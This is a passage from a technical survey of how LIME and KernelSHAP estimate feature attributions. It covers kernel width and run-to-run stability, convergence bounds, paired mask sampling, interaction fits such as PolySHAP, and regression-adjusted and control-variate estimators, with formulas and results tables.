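| Euclidean, 5 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 0.00005 | 48 | 0.09 |
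| Euclidean, 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | about 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ or less |
| Cosine, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.99 |

The last row is the default in the image software, according to Garreau and Mardaoui. It uses cosine distance, which gives the weight

$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25 .$$

Cosine distance never exceeds 1, however many regions there are, while squared Euclidean distance grows with every region removed. The same width of 0.25 therefore gives a very mild weighting with cosine distance and a useless one with Euclidean distance. The original LIME paper recommends cosine distance for text and Euclidean for images, as SLDS-LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* also reports. Tan and colleagues cited this recommendation when they set the distance to Euclidean by hand. The severe instability they found therefore affects people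 who follow the recommendation for images and keep the width at 0.25, but not those who leave both settings at their defaults.

DEEL's library uses Euclidean distance with a default width of 45. Its documentation warns users to scale the width to their input size, because otherwise all similarities may be close to 0, which can produce poor results or undefined values.

Tan and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, using ResNet18 and 100 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 100 random classes. They explained each photograph with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked regions between runs by the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. At σ = 0.25 the index stayed around 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 top regions.

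The penalty caused only part of the instability at small σ. Removing it made LIME slightly more stable, but too few masks still carried weight to determine all the coefficients. Giving every mask a weight of 1 helped more, but this also changes the target to the Banzhaf values. At σ = 1 and σ = 5, neither change affected stability much.

### The convergence theorems

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME for images does settle down. Suppose the output never exceeds M in absolute value, and leave out the penalty, which hardly matters under the default weights. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the coefficient vector, and η the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Then it is enough to draw

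$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\max(M, M^2)\, d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

masks, up to a constant that their supplement gives as 2²¹, or about two million.

The factor 1/ε² is the usual square-root law. M sets the scale of the output and is 1 for a probability. The required n grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks. With d = 50, reducing that probability from 5% to 0.5% adds only about a quarter to n.

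The other two factors come from the proof. LIME's solution is Â⁻¹b̂, as in KernelSHAP, except that both averages now carry the weights π and each mask has a leading 1 for the intercept. Let A and b be their expected values. Once Â is close enough to A,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\| \le 2\|A^{-1}\|\,\|\hat b-b\| + 2\|A^{-1}\|^2\,\|b\|\,\|\hat A-A\| .$$

The second term determines the result. Garreau and Mardaoui show that ‖A⁻¹‖ is at most 8d·e^{1/ν²}. The length of b is at most about M√d, and the gap between Â and A is of order d/√n. Substituting these bounds into the term gives an error of order M·d^{3.5}·e^{2/ν²}/√n. Solving for n squares the other factors, which gives d⁷ and e^{4/ν²}. The exponential comes from using the kernel's smallest possible weight, e^{−1/(2ν²)}, as the lower bound for every mask. Only the mask with everything removed has that weight, and typical masks have weights of about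 0.5.

With d = 50, the factor d⁷ alone is 7.8 × 10¹¹, nearly a billion times the default number of masks. At ν = 0.25, the exponential multiplies this by 6 × 10²⁷. Including the constant and setting M = 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05 brings the bound to roughly 10⁴⁹ masks. Measuring every possible mask would take far fewer evaluations, since 50 regions have only about 10¹⁵ different masks.

The theorem therefore proves convergence but doesn't help in choosing n. Garreau and Mardaoui say that they control the error poorly when d is large or ν is small. To see how loose the bound is, suppose three of the 50 regions show the bicycle from the earlier example, and the classifier needs all three. By the variance formula for equal weights, between 1,000 and 2,000 masks bring the typical error of the whole coefficient vector down to 0.1.

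The more useful half of their work is an exact formula for the limit. For a very wide kernel it reduces to

$$\beta_i = 2\big(E[v(z) \mid z_i = 1] - E[v(z)]\big),$$

which is the Banzhaf value again. If a classifier detects a shape that spreads over p regions, each of those regions gets about 1/2^{p−1} and the others about 0. Garreau and Mardaoui checked such predictions on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 masks, the default penalty included, and the fitted coefficients agreed well with the formula.

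Tan and colleagues derive a corresponding bound for the Euclidean kernel, with the penalty included:

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta},$$

where δ is again the failure probability. (The theorem in the main text has d⁹, 2^{8d} and e^{8/σ²}, but the appendix proves this better version.) The argument is the same, and the new factor 2^{4d} comes from ‖A⁻¹‖. With a narrow Euclidean kernel, almost all the weight in A belongs to the full mask, which a fair coin produces once in 2^d draws. ‖A⁻¹‖ can then be of order 2^d, and the bound depends on its fourth power. For d = 50 and σ = 0.25 this comes to about 10⁹⁶ before constants.

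### Drawing masks from the weighted distribution

The remedy in *GLIME* is to draw the useful masks more often instead of drawing all masks equally and then discounting most of them. If each mask's probability is proportional to its old probability times its weight, every mask in the sample can have a weight of 1 and the target stays the same. For the Euclidean kernel this is very simple. The sampler keeps each region independently with probability

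$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}} .$$

Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. At d = 20 and σ = 1, it removes about five regions per mask. All 1,000 masks are effective, compared with about 21 when masks are drawn by coin tosses, and the method requires no extra computation.

The bound for GLIME-Binomial is

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta},$$

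which no longer contains 2^{4d}. Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. Two upper bounds can't establish that, since the true requirement may lie far below either of them. But the claim holds up for narrow kernels if one asks how many masks it takes before the data outweigh the penalty. At d = 20, σ = 0.25 and λ = 1, the formula for the shrinkage factor gives about nine trillion coin-toss masks and about nine million weighted draws. The ratio is 2²⁰, or 2^d.

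Nine million perturbations is still far too many for 20 regions. The kernel is so narrow that the target is nearly the effect of removing each region on its own, and 21 evaluations measure that effect exactly, one on the full image and one on each of the 20 images with a single region missing.

This affects how to interpret the reported stability. The table shows the average Jaccard index of the top 20 regions for GLIME-Binomial on ImageNet photographs, and the probability that a mask removes a given region.

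| σ | Probability of removal | 128 masks | 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row, at σ = 0.25, is very weak evidence that the explanations are any good. With 60 regions, a typical number for such photographs, fewer than one run in a hundred would remove any region in 1,024 masks. The other runs would classify the unchanged photograph 1,024 times. All regions would then get the same coefficient, and the list of the top 20 would depend on how the software breaks ties.

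With 1,024 masks, two runs share about 17 of their top 20 regions at σ = 1, and about 16 at σ = 5, where the new sampler is almost the same as coin tosses. So even when all the masks count, a thousand are not enough for two runs to agree on the full top 20. Many regions of a photograph presumably have similar small effects, and the differences between those effects are the hardest to estimate.

Tan and colleagues also propose GLIME-Gauss, which adds slight random noise to the input instead of removing regions. Its Jaccard index was between 0.86 and 0.92 at every width and sample size they report. Unlike GLIME-Binomial, it does not estimate LIME's target. Its coefficients describe how the model responds to small changes in the input, which may be quite different from how it responds to missing regions.

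### Kernel width, stability and fit

Because the kernel width matters so much, *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) chooses it automatically for tabular data. Tabular LIME draws new data points from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, rather than removing features. It then weights the points and fits the regression to them as usual.

Visani and colleagues found that widening the kernel makes explanations more stable but the linear model less accurate. They measure stability with an index between 0 and 1 that compares the coefficients from repeated runs, and accuracy with R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the linear fit explains. Accuracy falls because a straight line approximates a smooth curve well only over a short stretch, while stability rises because the line's slope is easier to estimate from points that are far apart.

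With OptiLIME, the user sets a target R², and the method searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it. On a toy problem with one feature and a target of 0.9, the search ran LIME 60 times for one explanation, trying 20 random widths and then 40 refined ones. A second test, with the same target, used NHANES I, a health survey with 79 features and 14,407 people. The model's risk score rose by 3.56 points per year of age for a 65-year-old in the survey and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old.

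A high R² on the fitted points can be misleading when the kernel is narrow. If the effective number of points is close to the number of coefficients, the linear model fits them almost perfectly whatever the black box does, just as any four masks with independent rows fitted the bicycle classifier exactly. Testing the linear model on new points from the same neighbourhood would reveal this problem.

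Widening the kernel also changes what LIME estimates. For the bicycle classifier, each region's coefficient falls from 1 to 1/4 as the kernel widens. Repeated runs may agree better with a wide kernel, but they then describe the effect of a broader range of perturbations, so the better agreement doesn't help someone who wants to know about small changes to this particular photograph.

Visani and colleagues also argue that LIME should drop the ridge penalty, because a penalty helps with noisy data and the predictions of a fixed model contain no noise. Dropping it seems right for narrow kernels, where they show that the penalty badly flattens the fitted line. Their argument about noise is less convincing, because the residual acts like noise in the coefficients even when the model is deterministic.

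### Repeated runs on text and documents

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained the same documents with between 1,000 and 7,000 masks and compared each explanation with one from the default 5,000. They did this for three text classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The average similarity was 82.0% and 84.0% on two of their data sets and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. They attribute the lower figure to the length of the reviews, since a longer text has more words and so more coefficients to estimate.

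Similarity improved quickly as the number of masks, n, increased, then levelled off. On IMDB, small changes in n made a large difference below about 4,000 masks. Burger and colleagues therefore criticise an earlier analysis that used 500 masks and, they argue, greatly overstated LIME's instability.

Comparing each run with a 5,000-mask baseline does not quite measure run-to-run stability, because the baseline is itself a random run. If the two samples are independent, the variance of the difference between a coefficient from n masks and the baseline coefficient is proportional to 1/n + 1/5,000, whereas for two runs of n masks each it is proportional to 2/n. The variance against the baseline is therefore 60% of the variance between two equal runs at n = 1,000, and 120% at n = 7,000. Even an infinitely large sample would disagree with the baseline, so some of the levelling-off comes from the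 baseline and would happen with any explanation method that samples.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared runs with equal settings. They explained a ResNet-50 classifier's predictions for scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and computed the Spearman correlation between repeated runs. This correlation is 1 when two runs rank all regions identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They used no penalty, a width of 1 and between 100 and 8,000 masks.

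The choice of regions made a huge difference. With Quickshift, the usual algorithm for dividing photographs into super-pixels, the average correlation was only 0.432. SLIC, another super-pixel algorithm, reached 0.792. Boxes around the blocks of text on the page gave 0.933, and a plain grid of four by four squares gave 0.975. (Telnoff and colleagues do not say how many masks lie behind these averages.)

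The paper attributes stability to regions that match the structure of a document, but the number of regions probably matters more. The four-by-four grid ignores the content of the page and has the best score. When the space around the text boxes was filled with finer grids, the correlation fell steadily, from 0.875 with a single background region to 0.615 with a 30-by-10 grid. More regions also took more masks to stabilise. The weights are unlikely to be the cause, because the kernel as printed uses the distance and not its square, so nearly 90% of the masks count whatever the number of regions.

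Spearman correlation also gives all ranks equal weight. A fine grid contains many patches of blank margin with coefficients near zero, and their order is mostly random. Two runs can identify the same important regions and still have a low correlation.

The most stable regions were not the most informative. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals the class, and the classifier had learned to use it. In a check of 60 documents, the code ranked first in 15 when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC regions, it ranked in the top five in only five of those 15. A grid cell covers a sixteenth of a page, which is too coarse to separate the code from the text around it, so the grid's high stability would not help anyone discover that the classifier relies on the code.

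### Deterministic variants

Removing the randomness also makes repeated runs agree. DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, replaces the random samples with real training data. It groups the training set by hierarchical clustering, uses nearest neighbours to find the cluster that fits the case being explained, and fits a linear model to that cluster's data. Two runs on the same training set therefore give identical coefficients.

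Visani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both object that the approximation may be bad in regions with few training points. In the bicycle example, one set of four masks gave every region a coefficient of 1 and another gave 0, although the Banzhaf value is 1/4. A method that always used one of these sets would give the same wrong coefficients on every run. Fixing the random seed also makes ordinary LIME deterministic, but it doesn't bring the coefficients closer to the target.

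DLIME's variation comes from the training data. A hospital that had recorded a different sample of patients would get different clusters and coefficients, but rerunning the program would not reveal this. The error can be large because the data fix the number of points in each cluster, which may be small. With 79 features, as in the health survey, a cluster of fewer than 80 people is too small to determine the coefficients of an unpenalised linear model with an intercept. LIME can draw more samples when it has too few, but DLIME has to use a larger, less local cluster.

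## Pairing each mask with its complement, and fitting interactions

Paired sampling is simple. The user evaluates each drawn mask together with its complement, which keeps exactly the units the first mask removes. This usually brings the coefficients closer to their target, which fixing the random seed does not do.

In KernelSHAP, pairing each mask with its complement cancels part of the residual, including every two-way interaction, but doubles the variance from the remaining part. A richer fit, with interaction terms or decision trees, can shrink the residual further but needs more evaluations to work well.

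### What cancels within a pair

KernelSHAP forces the coefficients to add up to v(**1**) − v(**0**). If the coefficients of the units in z sum to zᵀβ, those of the remaining units must sum to v(**1**) − v(**0**) − zᵀβ. The errors of the linear model on the two masks are therefore

$$v(\mathbf 0) + z^\top\beta - v(z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(\mathbf 1) - z^\top\beta - v(\mathbf 1 - z).$$

The sum of their squares rearranges to

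$$\tfrac12\Big((2z-\mathbf 1)^\top\beta - \big[v(z)-v(\mathbf 1-z)\big]\Big)^2 + \tfrac12\Big(v(z)+v(\mathbf 1-z)-v(\mathbf 0)-v(\mathbf 1)\Big)^2 .$$

Only the first term contains β, so the second doesn't affect the fit. Each pair acts as a single record whose output is the difference v(z) − v(**1** − z).

Any value function is the sum of an even part, ½[v(z) + v(**1** − z)], and an odd part, ½[v(z) − v(**1** − z)]. Swapping a mask for its complement leaves the even part unchanged and flips the sign of the odd part. Paired KernelSHAP's estimates therefore don't depend on the even part.

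A two-way interaction z₁z₂ equals 1 when both units are present. Its difference between a mask and the complement is

$$z_1z_2 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2) = z_1 + z_2 - 1 = \tfrac12(2z_1-1) + \tfrac12(2z_2-1).$$

An additive model with a coefficient of ½ for each of the two units would give exactly the same difference. The interaction has therefore become linear and adds no error. The Shapley value also assigns half of the interaction to each unit.

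### Exact Shapley values for two-way interactions

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP returns exact Shapley values whenever v has no interactions among three or more units and the design has full rank. In the earlier three-unit example, v = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 4z₁z₂, two complementary pairs are enough when added to the empty and full masks. The empty and full masks give outputs of 0 and 10, so the coefficients sum to 10. The output is 3 with unit 1 alone and also 3 with units 2 and 3, so β₁ − β₂ − β₃ = 0. It is 2 with unit 2 alone and 4 with units 1 and 3, so β₂ − β₁ − β₃ = −2. The only solution is β₁ = 5, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = 1, which are the exact Shapley values.

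In general this takes d − 1 pairs plus the empty and full masks, or 2d evaluations. For 20 units that is 40 evaluations, too few to determine the 190 interaction coefficients of a quadratic value function. They are still enough to determine the Shapley values, which depend on those coefficients only through sums.

(Mayer and Wüthrich ask for d − 1 linearly independent masks. The masks must also be independent of the full mask. A mask and its own complement are linearly independent of each other, but they form the same pair and supply only one equation.)

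Pairing raises the minimum number of evaluations KernelSHAP needs for a unique solution from d + 1 to 2d, because each pair of evaluations supplies only one equation.

Mayer and Wüthrich also propose testing whether a model has only two-way interactions by running paired KernelSHAP on every possible set of d − 1 independent masks and checking whether the answers agree. If they differ, the model must have higher-order interactions, but agreement doesn't prove that it has none. For example, a model that outputs 1 when an even number of its four units are present and −1 otherwise has a four-way interaction. Every mask has the same output as its complement, so every paired fit returns four zeros.

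### When pairing increases the error

Coin-toss masks show the trade-off most clearly. Let σ_e² and σ_o² be the variances of the even and odd parts of the residual, and σ_ε² that of the evaluation noise. With n evaluations, the variance of each coefficient is approximately

$$\frac{4(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{n}\;\text{ for independent masks,}\qquad \frac{4(2\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{n}\;\text{ for pairs.}$$

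The even part disappears. The odd part counts double, because the residual at the complement is just the residual at z with its sign reversed. The second evaluation therefore says nothing new about the odd part, and there are only n/2 independent records. Evaluation noise is the same either way if each evaluation has its own independent noise. So pairing helps when the even part of the residual has more variance than the odd part, and hurts when it has less. (The formulas and the examples in this subsection are the author's own arithmetic.)

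With a = z₁ − ½, b = z₂ − ½ and c = z₃ − ½, the residual 4ab is even, so pairing removes it entirely. The residual 8abc is odd and always equals +1 or −1, so its variance is 1. Each coefficient then has variance 4/n with independent masks and 8/n with pairs.

Real interactions usually contain both parts. The bicycle classifier, which needs all three regions, has the residual

$$\tfrac12(ab+ac+bc) + abc .$$

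The even part has variance 3/64 and the odd part 1/64. Pairing therefore halves the variance of each coefficient, from 1/(4n) to 1/(8n). The advantage shrinks quickly as the classifier requires more regions. If it needs four regions, independent masks take 1.4 times as many evaluations as paired masks to reach the same accuracy. The ratio is 1.2 for five regions and 1.01 for ten.

The same rule holds for KernelSHAP in large samples. In the matrix M from Mayer and Wüthrich's normal approximation, the even and odd parts of the gap δ contribute separately, and pairing removes the even part's contribution and doubles the odd part's. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the asymptotic variance, but their proposition compares n pairs with n single masks. The paired estimate therefore uses twice as many evaluations, and the guarantee does not hold at equal budgets.

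Covert and Lee, who proposed paired sampling for KernelSHAP, did compare equal budgets. Their Theorem 1 concerns the unbiased version. Let β̄₂ₙ be the estimate from 2n independent masks and β̌ₙ the estimate from n pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar\beta_{2n}) - \mathrm{Cov}(\check\beta_n) = \frac{1}{2n}\,C\,G_v\,C^\top, \qquad G_v = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(Zv(Z),\,(\mathbf 1-Z)v(\mathbf 1-Z)\big),$$

with C the same matrix as in the earlier variance formula. If G_v is positive semi-definite, meaning that aᵀG_v a ≥ 0 for every vector a, pairing cannot increase the variance of any Shapley estimate or of any weighted sum of them. In large samples the paired confidence region then lies inside the unpaired one.

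Not every model meets this condition, so Covert and Lee also prove a weaker result that always holds. No unit can be in both a mask and its complement, so the diagonal entries of G_v reduce to E[Z_i v(Z)]², which is never negative. They conclude that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley estimate.

The diagonal of G_v describes the separate entries of the vector b, but each Shapley estimate combines all of those entries through C, so a condition on the diagonal doesn't guarantee that pairing reduces the variance of the Shapley estimates. Take three units with v = 1 when only unit 1 is present, v = −1 when only units 2 and 3 are present, and v = 0 otherwise. With 2n evaluations, pairing reduces the variance of the first entry of b from 5/(72n) to 4/(72n), as the weaker condition implies. But it doubles the variance of all three Shapley estimates, from 4/(9n) to 8/(9n) for unit 1. This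 happens because v is purely odd, meaning that complementary masks have opposite values, so the second evaluation in each pair adds no information.

The cancellation from pairing also requires a mask and its complement to carry equal weight, as they do when masks are drawn by coin tosses or weighted by the Shapley kernel. LIME weights masks by their closeness to the full image, so the complement of a nearly full image, which is nearly blank, may get almost no weight. Studies that remove only 5% of a network's attention heads at a time can't use pairing either, because the complement would remove the other 95%.

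### Measured gains

In practice the even part seems to be much larger. Covert and Lee compared both estimators with and without pairing on four data sets. The table shows how many samples each estimator needs without pairing for every sample it needs with pairing, at the same mean squared error. The last column gives the author's rough calculation of what the variance rule implies about the original version's squared residual.

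| Data set | Unbiased KernelSHAP | Original KernelSHAP | Odd share of squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 3.0 | 12.7 | 4% |
| Bank marketing | 1.9 | 7.4 | 7% |
| German credit | 41 | 13.7 | 4% |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 20% |

The average speed-up for the original version is 9 times, a large gain for a change that needs no extra computation. However, this average comes from only four tabular data sets, three with boosted decision trees and one with a logistic regression.

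The unbiased version usually gains less because its noise depends on the whole output, not just the residual. The linear part of the output is odd apart from a constant, so pairing doubles its contribution. In the three-unit example, pairing reduces the variance for unit 3 from 55.6/n to 32.4/n in the unbiased version and from 2.7/n to zero in the original.

German credit is the exception, with a 41-fold gain. The unbiased version did badly on this data set earlier, possibly because the output has a large constant. A constant is even, so pairing cancels it, and the large gain is consistent with that explanation.

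A three-way interaction among some units can disturb paired KernelSHAP's coefficients for all the units. Paired PermutationSHAP, by contrast, adds the units one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the output, and then repeats this in the reverse order. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if some units interact only in pairs and only among themselves, a single order and its reverse give those units' exact Shapley values, however complicated the rest of the model is. In one of their examples with five units, the first unit interacted only with the second and had a Shapley value of −0.8153. Paired PermutationSHAP found this value with one order and its reverse, while paired KernelSHAP gave −0.8593 after 100 pairs.

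However, each order and its reverse take about 2d evaluations, while a KernelSHAP pair takes two. On a test function with ten units, PermutationSHAP had clearly less variance per sample, but KernelSHAP had less variance for the same number of evaluations.

### Equivalence with a quadratic fit

The exactness result covers only models without higher-order interactions. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove that, for any value function, KernelSHAP on paired masks gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as fitting a full quadratic model to those masks and computing its Shapley values. This requires only that the masks determine the quadratic model uniquely.

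In a quadratic model, single terms such as a are odd, while the constant and products such as ab are even. On paired masks, the squared error splits into one sum for the even part and another for the odd part, and the constraints at the empty and full masks split the same way. Adding two-way products therefore changes only the even half of the fit. Shapley values depend only on the odd half, which is the same as in KernelSHAP.

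Fumagalli and colleagues instead prove the theorem by writing out both solutions. They also noticed that fits with interactions up to order three and up to order four gave the same Shapley estimates on paired masks, and they conjecture that this holds for every odd order and the next even one. The argument above seems to prove this, at least when both fits are unique, because fourth-order products are even and adding them can't change the odd half.

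KernelSHAP obtains the answer with far fewer evaluations than an explicit quadratic fit. With 20 units, the quadratic model has 210 coefficients. The even products alone need at least 190 pairs, or 380 evaluations, besides the empty and full masks. Paired KernelSHAP needs 19 pairs for a unique solution.

Fumagalli and colleagues present the theorem as the reason pairing works so well for all games. It explains why two-way interactions do no harm, but it doesn't show that pairing always helps, because both methods in the theorem use paired masks. For example, with the residual 8abc, the paired fit has a large-sample variance of 8/n, twice that of a quadratic fit to independent coin-toss masks.

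### Adding three-way interactions

The method that gives the paper its name, PolySHAP, fits the interactions explicitly. The user picks a list of interactions, each a set T of two or more units, and adds a product term for each one. The model is then

$$v(z) \approx v(\mathbf 0) + \sum_i \beta_i z_i + \sum_T \beta_T \prod_{i\in T} z_i ,$$

with all coefficients together summing to v(**1**) − v(**0**). Afterwards the method divides each interaction equally among its members:

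$$\hat\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|} .$$

If the fit includes the term 4z₁z₂, units 1 and 2 each get 2 from it. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this equal split gives the exact Shapley values once the user has measured every mask, whichever interactions the fit includes. Leaving out an important interaction therefore adds noise when the user has measured few masks, but the estimates still converge to the Shapley values.

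The trouble is the number of coefficients:

| Highest interaction order | d = 14 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KernelSHAP) | 14 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 1,275 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 469 | 20,875 | 166,750 |

With paired masks, fitting two-way interaction terms doesn't improve the estimate, because KernelSHAP gives the same answer without them. The first improvement comes from three-way terms. There are 364 of these for 14 units and 19,600 for 50, and each pair gives only one equation for fitting them, so a full third-order fit for 50 units would need nearly 20,000 pairs.

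Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 units, using 30 inputs for each. The table gives mean squared errors on five of these tasks. All results use paired masks, and the methods in each row have the same budget.

| Model explained | Units | KernelSHAP | Half the three-way terms | All three-way terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, real estate | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
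| Random forest, housing | 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Random forest, census income | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the random forests, including all three-way terms reduced the error by a factor of about 60 to 1,900. For the two neural networks in the table the factor was only 1.2 or 1.3, and for ResNet18 and a larger vision transformer it was below three. The neural networks presumably have more interactions of order five and above, which a third-order fit leaves in the residual. The improvements seen on tabular data are therefore unlikely when explaining a neural network.

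On the real-estate task, fitting half the terms reduced the error by a factor of five, compared with 1,900 for all of them. On the film reviews, half the terms gave a lower error than the full set. On a breast-cancer task with 30 units, adding half the three-way terms made the error nearly four times as large as KernelSHAP's. Extra coefficients reduce the residual, but if the budget is too small they are poorly estimated, which can add more error than leaving the interactions out.

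With 60 or more units, the budget of at most 20,000 evaluations allowed only a small selection of three-way terms, and the improvements were modest. Adding terms also slows the regression, since its running time grows with the square of the number of coefficients. This matters little when each evaluation is a pass through a large network, but for a fast model such as a small forest, the regression can take up most of the total running time.

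### Tree models with a correction step

PolySHAP works because polynomials have Shapley values that are easy to compute. Decision trees do too. And because Shapley values are linear in v, any approximation f satisfies

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f).$$

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, build their method, Regression MSR, on this identity. They fit f to the sampled masks, compute its Shapley values exactly, and then estimate the Shapley values of whatever f missed:

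$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big[v(z_j)-f(z_j)\big]\,w_i(z_j).$$

The weight w_i(z) is positive when unit i is present and negative when it is absent. For Shapley values and a mask with s units present, drawn with probability q(z), it is

$$w_i(z) = \frac{1}{d\,q(z)}\times\begin{cases} 1\big/\binom{d-1}{s-1} & \text{if } z_i = 1,\\[2pt] -1\big/\binom{d-1}{s} & \text{if } z_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

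Using f makes the noise depend on the squared gap between v and f, whereas the method without f would be the noisy direct average described earlier. With different weights w_i, the method also works for Banzhaf values and other weightings of the marginal contributions.

The correction works properly only when it is computed on masks that were not used to train f. A flexible tree model fits its training masks closely, so its errors there are too small, and a correction based on them leaves the estimate too close to φ_i(f). Witter and colleagues therefore divide the masks into ten groups. They train f on nine groups, compute the correction on the tenth, repeat this for each group, and average the ten results. This procedure, called cross-fitting, makes the estimate unbiased.

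Cross-fitting requires training ten models instead of one. For tree models, training a single model on all the masks was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of data set and weighting, and the single-model version's error was typically 1.8 times as large. For a linear f, cross-fitting made hardly any difference and was more accurate in 53 of the 112. With Shapley values and a single linear fit, the correction is exactly zero because least squares has already removed everything it would correct.

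Their experiments cover eight data sets, with 40 evaluations per unit. The table gives the average squared error of the Shapley estimates, relative to the size of the true values. The number in brackets is the method's error divided by the tree version's. Leverage SHAP is a form of KernelSHAP that draws masks by leverage score.

| Method | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Regression MSR with trees | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ (1) |
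| Leverage SHAP | 4.57 × 10⁻⁴ (3.4) |
| Regression MSR with a linear model | 5.35 × 10⁻⁴ (4.0) |
| KernelSHAP | 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ (6.5) |
| PermutationSHAP | 1.48 × 10⁻³ (11) |

The averages combine very different results. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the tree version's error was about 280 times lower on the NHANES health survey, 31 times lower on census income, and 1.5 times higher on real estate. The NHANES comparison favors the tree version because the model being explained was a random forest, as it was for all data sets with 30 or more units, and another tree model can easily imitate a random forest. The census model was a neural network, so trees can also help when the model being explained isn't tree-based.

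A tree model has no fixed number of unknowns, but it needs enough masks to approximate v well. Witter and colleagues found the tree version less accurate than KernelSHAP at small budgets. However, ProxySPEX, which also fits trees but has no correction step, does better than KernelSHAP when there are at most about five evaluations per unit. Fumagalli and colleagues report poor results for Regression MSR on an artificial task with 60 units in correlated groups, where XGBoost, the tree software, approximated v badly.

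Witter and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the cross-fitted estimate. If the user takes at least k²d/(εδ) evaluations, where k is the number of groups, then with probability 1 − δ the squared error is at most ε times a weighted sum of the squared gaps between v and the worst of the fitted models. For 20 units, ten groups, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 400,000 evaluations, more than a third of all possible masks. The method did well in experiments with only 40 evaluations per unit, so the theorem is more useful for showing that a better approximation reduces the error than for choosing n.

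### Control variates

An approximation can also help without any fitting to the masks. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* uses the derivatives of the model at the input to build one. It estimates the Shapley values of the model and of the approximation from the same masks. The exact Shapley values of the approximation are available from a formula, so the error of the second estimate is known, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the first:

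$$\hat\phi_i^{\text{CV}} = \hat\phi_i^{\text{model}} - \alpha_i\big(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}} - \phi_i^{\text{approx}}\big).$$

The best α_i multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance. The paper reports reductions of up to 90%. A 90% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.95 and has the same effect as using ten times as many masks. An approximation that correlates weakly with the model helps little, since 75% of the variance remains at ρ = 0.5.

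When absent features take values drawn independently of the present ones, the approximation is a second-order Taylor expansion, a quadratic function with the same value, slopes and curvature as the model at that input. Only the d multipliers α_i need estimating from the sample. The expansion requires d first derivatives and d(d + 1)/2 second derivatives, a total of 230 for 20 features.

Decision trees have no useful derivatives, and ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives because they are piecewise linear. For random forests, the paper instead uses differences between outputs at well-separated inputs. With 20 features, this takes roughly 230 extra model runs, which is small compared with the paper's KernelSHAP experiments, which used 1,000 masks with ten draws each. However, the number of extra runs grows with the square of the number of features.

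If the value function instead accounts for correlations between features, the paper uses only a first-order expansion. The exact Shapley values then involve averages over all orderings of the features. The user can estimate these averages once and reuse them for every input, so this version is more suitable for explaining many predictions than a single one.

The paper suggests combining control variates with paired sampling for additional benefit. For KernelSHAP with the second-order expansion, adding the control variate to paired sampling can't reduce the mask-sampling noise further. When absent features are drawn independently, a quadratic model gives a value function with at most two-way interactions, and paired KernelSHAP already computes the Shapley values of that function exactly. The two terms in the brackets are therefore equal, and the correction is zero. If each v(z) comes from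 a few random draws, the correction can still remove some of the evaluation noise, because the same draws affect both estimates.

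## Choosing masks by leverage score

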